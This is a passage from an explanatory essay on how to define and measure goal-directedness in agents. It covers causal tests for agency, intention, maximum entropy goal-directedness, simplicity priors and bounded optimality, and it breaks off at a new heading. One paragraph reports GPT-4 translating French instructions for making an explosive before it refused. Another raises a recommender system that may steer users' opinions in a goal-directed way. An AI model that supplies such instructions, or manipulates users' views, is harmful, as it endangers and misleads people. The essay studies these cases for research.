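The learning mouse responds to changes in the smell, the cheese's location, the ice and the taste, so arrows run from all four mechanisms to its policy. Only the arrow from the gain passes both checks. It passes the first because the gain has no downstream effects to cut off, and the second because the mouse stops responding to the taste when both arms hold the same cheese. The ice fails the first check. If the mouse got the same meal wherever it ended up, it would no longer adjust to slipping, so reaching the cheese is only a means. The procedure therefore labels the turn a decision and the gain a utility, which matches our intuitive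 description. The reflex mouse follows the smell in every row, so no arrow runs into its policy and the procedure finds no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure always gives the right answer under certain assumptions, mainly that agents choose a best policy after every change, never switch between equally good policies without a reason, and can learn of any change the experimenter makes. The careless mouse that learns still fits the informal definition, but its policy is never the best one, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also assumes that each agent has its own utility and can affect it through its own decisions. If a robot and a person share a utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's utility, the procedure can miss one of them.

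The procedure can also give less obvious results. Some researchers worried that a system recommending content would push people towards extreme opinions, because such people are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user's original opinions to make the predictions. In the ordinary causal graph, the user's altered opinions have no effect on this reward, so the design looks safe. But engineers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

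### The rock in the pipe

Suppose a rock rolls into a pipe and happens to be the right size to block it. No other rock would stop the water better. Kenton and colleagues use this example to show how something can serve an end by accident. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run past it, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would have fetched a bigger rock.

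This view's clearest advantage over the as-if theory is that it doesn't count a rock blocking a pipe as goal-directed. The as-if theory cannot exclude the rock, because every behaviour is optimal for some goal and belief. If we say that the rock "wants" to block the pipe, we have to explain why it would do nothing if the pipe were wider. We could answer that the rock doesn't believe the pipe is wider, but nobody knows how to inform a rock of such a change, whereas we know what would count as informing a firm or a mouse.

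### Effects that an agent acts for

Knowing that a system adapts does not tell us which of its effects it aims to cause. A person who drives to work uses petrol, warms the engine and arrives at the office, but only arriving is the purpose of the journey. According to the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good.

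In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurers were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

We can check this in the maze by adding a bell that rings whenever the mouse enters the arm the smell came from. If we guarantee the mouse whatever cheese it would have found by following the smell, going against it scores at least 0.9, and the reason for following has gone. If we guarantee only that the bell rings, going against the smell still scores 0.1. The mouse intends to find the cheese, and the bell is a side effect. In general, if π is the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and Y the intended outcomes,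 the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π]

Y must also contain no unnecessary outcomes. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, when none of these would be enough by itself. If all three were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would have no reason to give, so she intends all three. Guaranteeing the charity's newsletter as well would make no difference, so Y excludes it.

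This definition relies on what the agent believes and wants, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version based on behaviour, in which we fix an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses a best policy after every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They apply the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, kept running to the end of the level when researchers put the coin in front of it, so it was not running only to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it could take a coin nearby.

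Ward and colleagues' tests of the language model GPT-4 also show how the behavioural version can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was taken as given, so on a simple reading GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to change one fact about the world, but it may also have changed GPT-4's beliefs or goals.

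### Agents relative to a rationality and a utility

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the causal view to groups. They first separate what an agent wants from how rationally the agent pursues it, which Kenton and colleagues' procedure combines.

A rationality relation specifies, for every setting of the other mechanisms, which policies an agent with a given utility function might adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly consider best response, which allows only policies with the highest expected utility. A system is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if the relation allows its policy in every setting. The reflex mouse is no longer a best-response agent for cheese, because in some versions of the maze the best policy is to go against the smell. The careless mouse that learns is not one either, but it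 would be an agent under a relation that allows any policy within 0.2 of the best, since it scores 0.74 where the best is 0.9. A loose enough relation would allow every policy.

The triviality problem returns here, because every variable is a best-response agent for a constant utility function, so anything counts as an agent if we may choose any utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that describing something as an agent with a constant utility yields no false predictions, but no substantial ones either. They define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings. This excludes the rock, but taken literally it does not exclude a mouse that changes direction at random moments while the experimenter makes changes, because a constant utility permits that behaviour too. The condition also needs a restriction on utilities, which was the weak point of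 the as-if theory as well.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a simpler model with one agent correctly describes what several parts do together, including how they respond to interventions. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the critic tries to predict rewards and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part tries to maximise the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the system as a whole does, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a one-step version. They also prove, under some conditions, that parts which never respond to changes elsewhere cannot form a non-trivial agent just by being described as a unit.

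Whether a group acts as one agent can depend on how its members decide. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. When each country took the median of its citizens' votes, the average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 5.077, worse than the 4.645 for predicting no change. The countries' utility functions had the same mathematical form as the citizens', which probably helped. The simulation was an illustration, not a study of real countries.

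### Which variables and which changes

The causal test requires someone to choose the variables, and the answer can depend on that choice. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. A factory builds the thermometer from the blueprint, and the thermometer then gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the utility if we leave out the readings instead. Each answer is reasonable for the question the modeller had in mind, but whether something counts as a decision or a utility then depends on how we describe the system.

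In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. Readers discussing Kenton and colleagues' paper online made the similar complaint that a real animal does not come with its variables already sorted. A co-author replied that a repeated game supplies a natural way to sort them, since whatever stays fixed within a round and can change between rounds is a mechanism. This works well for a mouse that visits the same maze every day, but, as the commenter Roman Leventov observed, it helps less with a person who thinks for a moment and changes her whole approach halfway through a round.

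The choice of interventions also matters. If the smell's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, following it is still the best policy, and a perfectly rational mouse will behave as before. The experimenter must find a change large enough to make another policy better, so she needs some idea of the mouse's goal before she starts. If a mouse does not respond, it may not care about cheese, it may not have noticed the change, or she may have stopped the experiment too soon.

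### Who does the adapting

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once training ends, the policy is fixed and will generally not adapt to new consequences.

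Kenton and colleagues regard this as a discovery about simple agents, which owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. When a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, one of the authors replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The same author contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved, but had not yet worked out the idea.

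MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation happens at different speeds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, and a species in a cold climate may grow thicker fur over many generations. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. We could then ask how fast and how well something adapts, instead of only whether it does.

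This is a sensible way to describe the cases, but it makes whether something counts as an agent depend on its history. A rock that rolled into the pipe is not an agent, even with its history included. An identical rock fitted by a plumber is part of a larger system that is an agent, because the plumber would have chosen a different rock for a wider pipe. Leventov objected that most people think of an agent as a physical object, not as an object together with the process that made it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead considers only the machine as it is now, and whether we can consistently interpret its states as beliefs in a decision problem. The disagreement matters most for frozen systems. A thermostat's designers' intentions are irrelevant to what the thermostat itself will do when the heater changes, but they largely explain why it behaves so usefully in an ordinary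 house.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", but also requires the system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Evolution would presumably fail this condition, because it adapts reflexes without representing anything.

### Experiments that nobody can run

The full procedure would be a lot of work even for the mouse. Five variables and their five mechanisms make ten variables in all, with 90 possible arrows between them. If each had only two settings, ruling out one arrow could take 256 comparisons, one for every way of fixing the other eight. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist, but measuring a mechanism still means watching many visits, strictly speaking infinitely many, after the mouse has finished learning.

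For other systems, the necessary interventions are impossible. Leventov argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and we know it only through the variable it controls, the modeller has made it up and could have made up a different one. The author replying for Kenton and colleagues conceded that no one can yet run an algorithm that lists the agents in a real environment. But the author held that the experiment only has to be possible in principle, since that forces people to say exactly what they mean when they call something an agent.

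This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help an observer who doesn't already know how the system would respond. We can work out a thermostat's response by tracing its wiring. An ant's readiness to fight for its nest is harder to test. The same author attributes it to a decision by evolution, but nobody can repeat the ant's evolution with different enemies to see whether it would have fought less.

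## Third view: behaviour that a utility function predicts

On the third view, a system's behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that a utility function helps us to predict it or describe it briefly. For example, an ant's behaviour is directed towards defending its nest if we predict its movements much better by assuming that it has this goal. We can test this by watching the ant and don't need to rerun its evolution, which would be impossible.

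On this view, an agent can make mistakes and still be goal-directed. Anyone who assumes that the careless mouse wants the cheese and trusts its nose will guess 80% of its turns correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Unlike the as-if theory, this view also lets us rank attributions by how well they predict behaviour. We can use "it wants the cheese" to predict what the mouse will do in a maze it has never visited, but we can't do that with "it believes that all is lost unless it turns exactly as it does".

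### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare how well two families of models explain the same record of behaviour. A device model gives the probability of each action directly from what the system has received and done so far. An agent model consists of a utility function and an error rate, ε. It predicts that the system takes the best action under that utility function with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does something else. The agent can still be learning about its environment, so the model can include beliefs as well as goals.

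Each family starts with a probability of one half. The members of a family share its half between them, and the family's prediction is the weighted average of theirs. If A is the probability that the agent family gave to the observed actions, and D the probability that the device family gave to them, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Suppose we watch a mouse on ten visits, five with the smell on each side. We consider only one goal, cheese, and treat all values of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. In this example, a device has a separate tendency to go left for each smell, and we also treat all values of these tendencies as equally likely beforehand.

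| Behaviour on ten visits | A | D | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the smell every time | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Follows it eight times, four with each smell | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Always goes left | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

The 1/11 is the average of (1 − ε)^10 over all values of ε. The device family has two tendencies to estimate, each from five visits. The average for each is 1/6, and their product is 1/36. The agent family therefore predicts the smell-follower better because it has one number to estimate instead of two. With 100 visits, the smell-follower's probability of being an agent rises to 0.96. The device family predicts the mouse that always goes left just as well as it predicts the smell-follower, but as a cheese-seeker that mouse has made five mistakes in ten visits.

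Ideally, the device family would contain every computer program that could produce behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give each program a prior weight of 2^−length, with length in bits, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. They suggest weighting utility functions in the same way. A short goal can then end up more probable than a long list of responses, even if both fit the behaviour perfectly.

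This version awkwardly limits the odds in favour of an agent, however long we watch. Some of the programs are planners, which take a utility function and compute the best action for it. A planner together with a utility function is also a program that turns inputs into outputs, so it counts as a device. If the planner is k bits long, D can never be less than about A/2^k, so the odds can never exceed about 2^k to 1. For a ten-bit planner, the limit is roughly a thousand to one.

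Orseau and colleagues propose a prior that also penalises computing time, which gives less weight to devices with a planner hidden inside. But this prior doesn't penalise agent models for the time their planning takes, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising utility functions twice as heavily, with weights of 2^(−2 × length). This is a sensible adjustment, but the probability that something is an agent then depends partly on how much we penalise each family of models for planning, and we can't determine the right penalty by watching the system.

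### When a purpose is shorter than a procedure

The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the length of the shortest program that produces a system's behaviour with the length of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. It defines the system's "telos" as the number of bits we save by describing the utility function instead of the program, apart from a fixed allowance for converting between the two. The title comes from the saying that humans are not utility optimisers but "adaptation executors", which carry out a collection of habits that evolution has put together.

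A utility function that gives 0 to everything is extremely short, and every behaviour is optimal for it. The essay therefore also counts the bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all those that are optimal for the utility function.

Suppose a mouse runs through 1,000 mazes with one fork each. A list of its turns takes 1,000 bits. If we have maps of the mazes and the mouse always goes to the cheese, we can replace the list with "it goes to the cheese". If both arms hold cheese in 100 of the mazes, the goal doesn't determine those turns, and we need another 100 bits to specify them. A utility function that assigns 0 to everything determines none of the turns, so it saves no bits. A utility function that rewards the mouse for following the list also saves none, because it has to contain the list. Comparing description lengths therefore rules out the trivial attributions that the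 as-if theory has to accept.

The essay's example of very high telos is a hypothetical AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. It could respond to many kinds of obstacles, but its goal would fit into a few lines of code. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, since the goal of giving the right answer to each calculation takes as long to describe as its behaviour. Humans fall somewhere in between.

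The paperclip example is less convincing than it looks. If the AI does whatever a planner would do with that goal, the planner and the goal together form a short program for its behaviour, so the behaviour was never complex. Similarly, "look at the map and turn towards the cheese" is a short procedure for all 1,000 mazes. The essay avoids this problem formally by measuring optimality against an ideal kind of prediction that no computer can carry out. With any planner we could run, knowing the goal shortens the description of the behaviour by at most roughly the length of the planner. A larger difference appears only when we also count computing time. A chess program that answered instantly from stored moves would need an enormous table, while one that worked out each move from the rules could be short but very slow.

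### Soft-optimal policies

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a utility function predicts behaviour, without measuring the length of anything. They first need to settle what behaviour a utility function predicts. If we predicted the best action with certainty, a single mistake would refute the prediction. The error rate ε allows for mistakes but treats them all alike, so an agent choosing between the best option, a nearly best one and a disastrous one would be as likely to choose the disastrous one as the nearly best one.

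Their solution uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, we choose the most random probability distribution that fits our assumptions, so that we do not accidentally assume anything more. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures randomness and is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. MacDermott and colleagues assume only that the system achieves a given expected utility. For each expected utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it.

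For a single decision, we can find this policy with ordinary calculus. We maximise the entropy while holding the expected utility fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1. The solution has log p(a) equal to β × EU(a) plus a constant, or

p(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal, and β is its rationality parameter. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the best action. A negative β favours the worse actions. Since the probabilities depend on the differences in expected utility, a costly mistake is less likely than a cheap one when β is positive.

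For the mouse, following the smell has an expected utility of 0.9 and going against it 0.1. A soft-optimal mouse therefore follows the smell with odds of exp(0.8β) to 1. The careless mouse's odds are four to one, which corresponds to β = 1.73.

If the mouse has several decisions to make, we start with the last and work backwards. The value of an earlier action includes what we can expect from the later choices, and for a soft-optimal policy that is

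(1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of b)

This equals the average value of the next choice plus the entropy of that choice divided by β, so when β is positive it includes a bonus for randomness. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in any Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, the method gives the unique most random policy for each attainable expected utility.

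### The score and the mouse

We can now compare the system's behaviour with these policies. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the observations and actions that actually occur. When the system makes several decisions, we add up their contributions. The first logarithm measures how well the soft-optimal policy predicted the action, and the second how well we would have done by guessing at random. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

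A soft-optimal policy that follows the smell with probability p scores 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p) + 1 for the careless mouse. The score is 0.15 bits for p = 0.6, 0.28 for p = 0.8 and 0.21 for p = 0.9. For p = 0.99 it falls to −0.34, because the policy gives a probability of only 0.01 to turning away from the smell, which the mouse does on one visit in five. The maximum is at p = 0.8, so MEG is 1 minus the entropy of an 80% chance, or 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

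In general, the best β is the one at which the soft-optimal policy gets the same expected utility as the real system (0.74 here). A computer can find it by raising β a little whenever the system does better than the policy and lowering it a little whenever the system does worse.

| Policy | Expected utility | Best-fitting chance of following the smell | MEG for cheese, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
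| Always follow the smell | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow it 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always go against the smell | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because assuming that it wants cheese does not help us predict it.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each bit doubles the odds. Over ten visits, the perfect smell-follower scores 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1, and the careless mouse scores 2.8 bits on average, or about 7 to 1. A system that makes more decisions can provide more evidence, so it can score higher without being more single-minded.

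### What the score ignores and what it rewards

The lowest score is 0, which a uniformly random policy always gets. The highest is log n for each decision, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Uniqueness matters because when several actions serve a goal equally well, the goal does not predict which one the system will take. Suppose a mouse can see three arms, two of which hold cheese, and always goes to the same one of the two. Its score for cheese is about 0.6 bits. If only that arm held cheese, the score would be about 1.6 bits.

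Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This improves on a common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which puts the utilities straight into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1. For example, a mouse can see some cheese and always goes to it. If cheese is worth 1 and its absence −1, the shortcut gives each of the mouse's turns a probability of 0.88. Doubling both utilities raises the probability to 0.98, although the mouse's preferences are the same. MEG doesn't change with the scale of the utilities because the best-fitting β adjusts to it.

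The constant may even be negative, whereas the classical theory, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it, allows only positive multipliers. A negative constant reverses the ranking of outcomes but leaves MEG unchanged, so a mouse that always goes against the smell still gets the full bit for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that a consistently bad result is as unlikely to be an accident as a consistently good one. They add that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

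A system scores 0 for any utility function that it cannot affect. If we propose that the mouse turns left to make it rain, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, which predicts no better than guessing.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's turn affects how full its stomach is only through the cheese, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards a full stomach. This is because we can turn any utility function over fullness into one over the cheese, by giving each outcome of the search for cheese the average utility of the fullness it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the predictions are the same. An observer can therefore detect a distant goal from its nearer means, but may be unable to tell from the behaviour whether the system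 is pursuing anything beyond the means.

### Which goals we consider

If we do not know a system's goal, we can compute its score for many utility functions and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues usually do this by choosing a variable and considering all utility functions over it. If the variable is whether the system finds cheese, there are effectively only three: finding it has higher utility, not finding it has higher utility, or the two are equal.

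The result depends heavily on which variable we choose. If we allow utilities over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the robot that only twitches counts as perfectly goal-directed towards twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They recommend choosing variables that exclude the actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

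Leaving out too many variables causes the opposite error. A mouse that always goes to the left arm because it is warm there scores 0 for cheese and 1 bit for warmth, so we will miss its goal if we never measure the temperature. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures the evidence a given set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not prove there is no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, and whether a grocery store full of different cheeses would suit it as well. We can separate some of these goals by putting the mouse in situations where they lead to different behaviour, but there is always a finer distinction to draw. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness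 in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, that the observer can design those environments, and that everything relevant is observable.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a maze with no cheese, where wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. They object that this makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. They concede that MEG is 0 in this case, but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. I think this is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because a mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese gives us no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

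### Which alternative we compare it with

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing. The reflex mouse, which follows the smell whatever it leads to, scores the full 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese, although "it follows the smell" predicts its turns just as well. The random baseline also depends on which actions we list. If we add staying at the fork, where there is nothing to eat, the mouse's score rises from 1 bit to about 1.6, although its behaviour is the same.

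Comparing agents with devices tests the goal against a more serious alternative, but the result depends on which devices we choose. In the ten-visit example, each device had a separate tendency for each smell. If each device instead has a single tendency to follow the smell, the device family also gives the smell-follower's record a probability of 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent then drops from 0.77 to exactly one half, even though its behaviour is the same.

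Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares ways of generating policies at random. One way is to draw a reward function, favouring simpler ones, and then draw a policy that is optimal for it. Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, so Xu and Rivera suggest also drawing a tolerance and accepting any policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the maximum.

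### Whether simplicity can pick out the goal

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but this constant can be as large as we like. Orseau and colleagues answer that evidence soon outweighs the initial bias. This works for predicting what a system will do next, but less well for deciding whether it is an agent or a device, because the planner's length limits how far the odds can favour an agent, and that length also depends on the language. In a language with a very short command for "find the best action", hardly any system could look much more like an agent than like a device.

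Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a difficulty that remains even in a reasonable language. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Many such pairs produce the same policy. In one, the planner ignores rewards and carries out the policy. In another, the reward function rewards each action that the policy prescribes, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that pairs like these are among the simplest that fit, if the language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that reversing the sign of any reward function, and having the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

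Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description we would endorse is probably longer, because it has to say how a person's biases work. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake, which we cannot get from observation alone.

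Supporters of the predictive view make such an assumption when they model mistakes as random slips around the best action. It suits the careless mouse but not someone who makes the same mistake every time. MacDermott and colleagues can also reply that they measure how far a system pursues a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal it pursues. This reply covers the reversed sign, because reversing the sign of the utility function leaves MEG unchanged. But anyone who wants to know the mouse's goal still has to choose between seeking cheese and avoiding it.

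### Accidental matches and mistaken beliefs

A high score can also be a coincidence. Suppose that a mouse dislikes draughts and has no interest in cheese, and that in this maze a draught always comes from the side opposite the smell of cheese. Avoiding the draught takes the mouse towards the smell on every visit, so it gets the full bit for cheese. More visits to the same maze will only make us more confident in the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well only in the conditions where we measured it. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do in their test, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

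MEG also works out which actions are best from the real environment, not from what the system believes about it. A mouse that wants cheese but wrongly thinks that the smell marks the empty arm will always go to the arm without the smell. With the optional minus sign, it scores −1 bit for cheese, as if it were trying to avoid the cheese. Orseau and colleagues can allow for false beliefs by including them in the agent model, but this adds more models to choose from.

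Other agents complicate the predictions further. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first sees the second walk away, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which is true. To predict either mouse, we have to model what it thinks the other is doing, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

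Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that scores of this kind measure only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their probability subjective and expect it to vary with the observer's background knowledge. But the result is not arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same maze, the same utility function and random guessing as the alternative will calculate a score of 0.28 bits for the careless mouse.

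## Why goal-directed behaviour need not be optimal

A mouse that wants the cheese in one arm of a maze can fail to get it in four ways. It may follow a smell that usually leads to cheese and find the arm empty, which is bad luck. It may falsely believe, for example, that the smell marks the empty arm. It may decide to go left and then slip, which is an error in carrying out the choice. Or its ability to choose may be limited, for example because it forgets where the smell came from before it reaches the fork. The mouse fails to get the cheese in all four cases, but the cases differ in whether it chose the turn with the highest expected utility.

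### Bad luck and the ten miners

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a doctor who recommends vaccinating an infant during a smallpox outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The infant dies. Although the recommendation turned out to be wrong, it was right given what the doctor knew. Expected utility depends only on that knowledge, so a choice can maximise it and still turn out badly.

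A choice can be good even if it has no chance of turning out best, as the miners problem, from the same text, shows. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the water is rising. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If she blocks the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, and if she blocks the other, all ten die. If she blocks neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the shortest miner drowns. Suppose she thinks the two shafts are equally likely and wants to save as many miners as possible.

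| Act | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

She should block neither shaft, although she is certain it will not turn out to be the best act. Blocking whichever shaft the miners are in would have saved one more. An observer who knows where they are, and forgets that she doesn't, might conclude that she wants exactly one miner to die.

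We can infer something about her goal from her choice. If she cared only about saving all ten, with utility 1 for that outcome and 0 for any other, blocking either shaft would have expected utility 0.5 and blocking neither would have 0. Her choice also depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the miners are in A with probability q, blocking A saves 10q of them on average, so she should block it only if q is above 0.9.

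### False beliefs

Suppose instead that the rescuer is sure the miners are in A, but they are actually in B. She blocks A and all ten die. By her own beliefs, blocking A had an expected utility of 10, the highest possible. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that decision theory takes the expectation according to the agent's own beliefs, so even a perfectly rational agent need not know everything. Whether she should have been so sure is a separate question.

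An engineer who builds a rescue robot will judge it by the engineer's own probabilities rather than the robot's. In the formal part of their paper, Russell and Subramanian likewise use the designer's probabilities and utility function, which the agent need not represent. By that standard, a robot that is always sure the miners are in A is badly designed, even if it acts sensibly on that belief. We therefore have to say whose probabilities we are using when we call a policy optimal.

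False beliefs also produce a different pattern of failures from bad luck. The mouse that trusts an accurate smell misses the cheese on one visit in ten, while the mouse that takes the smell to mean the opposite misses it on nine. If the second mouse can learn, it should correct its mistake after enough visits. If it keeps missing the cheese as often, we have more reason to suspect that it wants something else.

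### Errors in carrying out the choice

The careless mouse follows the smell four times in five. Suppose that it always decides to follow the smell, but one time in five it moves in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The expected utility of deciding to follow is still 0.74, and that of deciding to go against the smell is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the mouse makes the better decision every time.

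Whether the mouse's policy is optimal depends on whether we count its feet as part of the mouse or part of its environment. If they are part of the environment, like ice on the floor, then the mouse's actions are its decisions and its policy is optimal. If they are part of the mouse, then its actions are its turns, and its policy is suboptimal because it gets 0.74 when 0.9 is possible.

An observer who sees only the turns cannot tell whether the mouse slips or decides carelessly, but could test this by doubling the value of the cheese. A mouse that slips should still turn the wrong way one time in five. A soft-optimal mouse, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, would follow the smell with odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The test is imperfect because an excited mouse may run faster and slip more.

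### Bounded optimality

Limits on an agent's ability to choose are harder to reconcile with expected utility, because the agent may actually choose a worse action than it could have. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the best move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents, which take the best action at every moment, do not exist outside trivial environments.

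In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should count the cost of deliberation when it maximises expected utility. But working out which calculations are worth doing is also a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by asking which program a designer should install. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

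l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility over every possible way of turning observations into actions, including ways that no program on machine M could carry out in time. In the chess example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs. At least one of these must have the best expected result in a tournament, though nobody knows which.

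They can identify the best program in simpler cases. In one, a machine reads the addresses on letters and must drop each letter in a bin before the next arrives. Their example of a random deadline has three rules, which take different times and have different average rewards. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds.

| Rule | Time needed | Average reward if it finishes | Chance of finishing | Value if used alone |
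|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Russell and Subramanian calculate that running all three rules in turn, from fast to slow, and using the best answer available at the deadline is also worth 0.25. No other order does better. A machine that uses only the medium rule is therefore bounded-optimal, although the slow rule gives better answers. If the deadline always came after eight seconds, the slow rule would be best.

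Bounded optimality accounts for an agent that falls short because it has too little time, but it is still a demanding standard. A chess program that is slightly worse than the best one its machine could run isn't bounded-optimal, even though it clearly plays to win.

### The absent-minded driver

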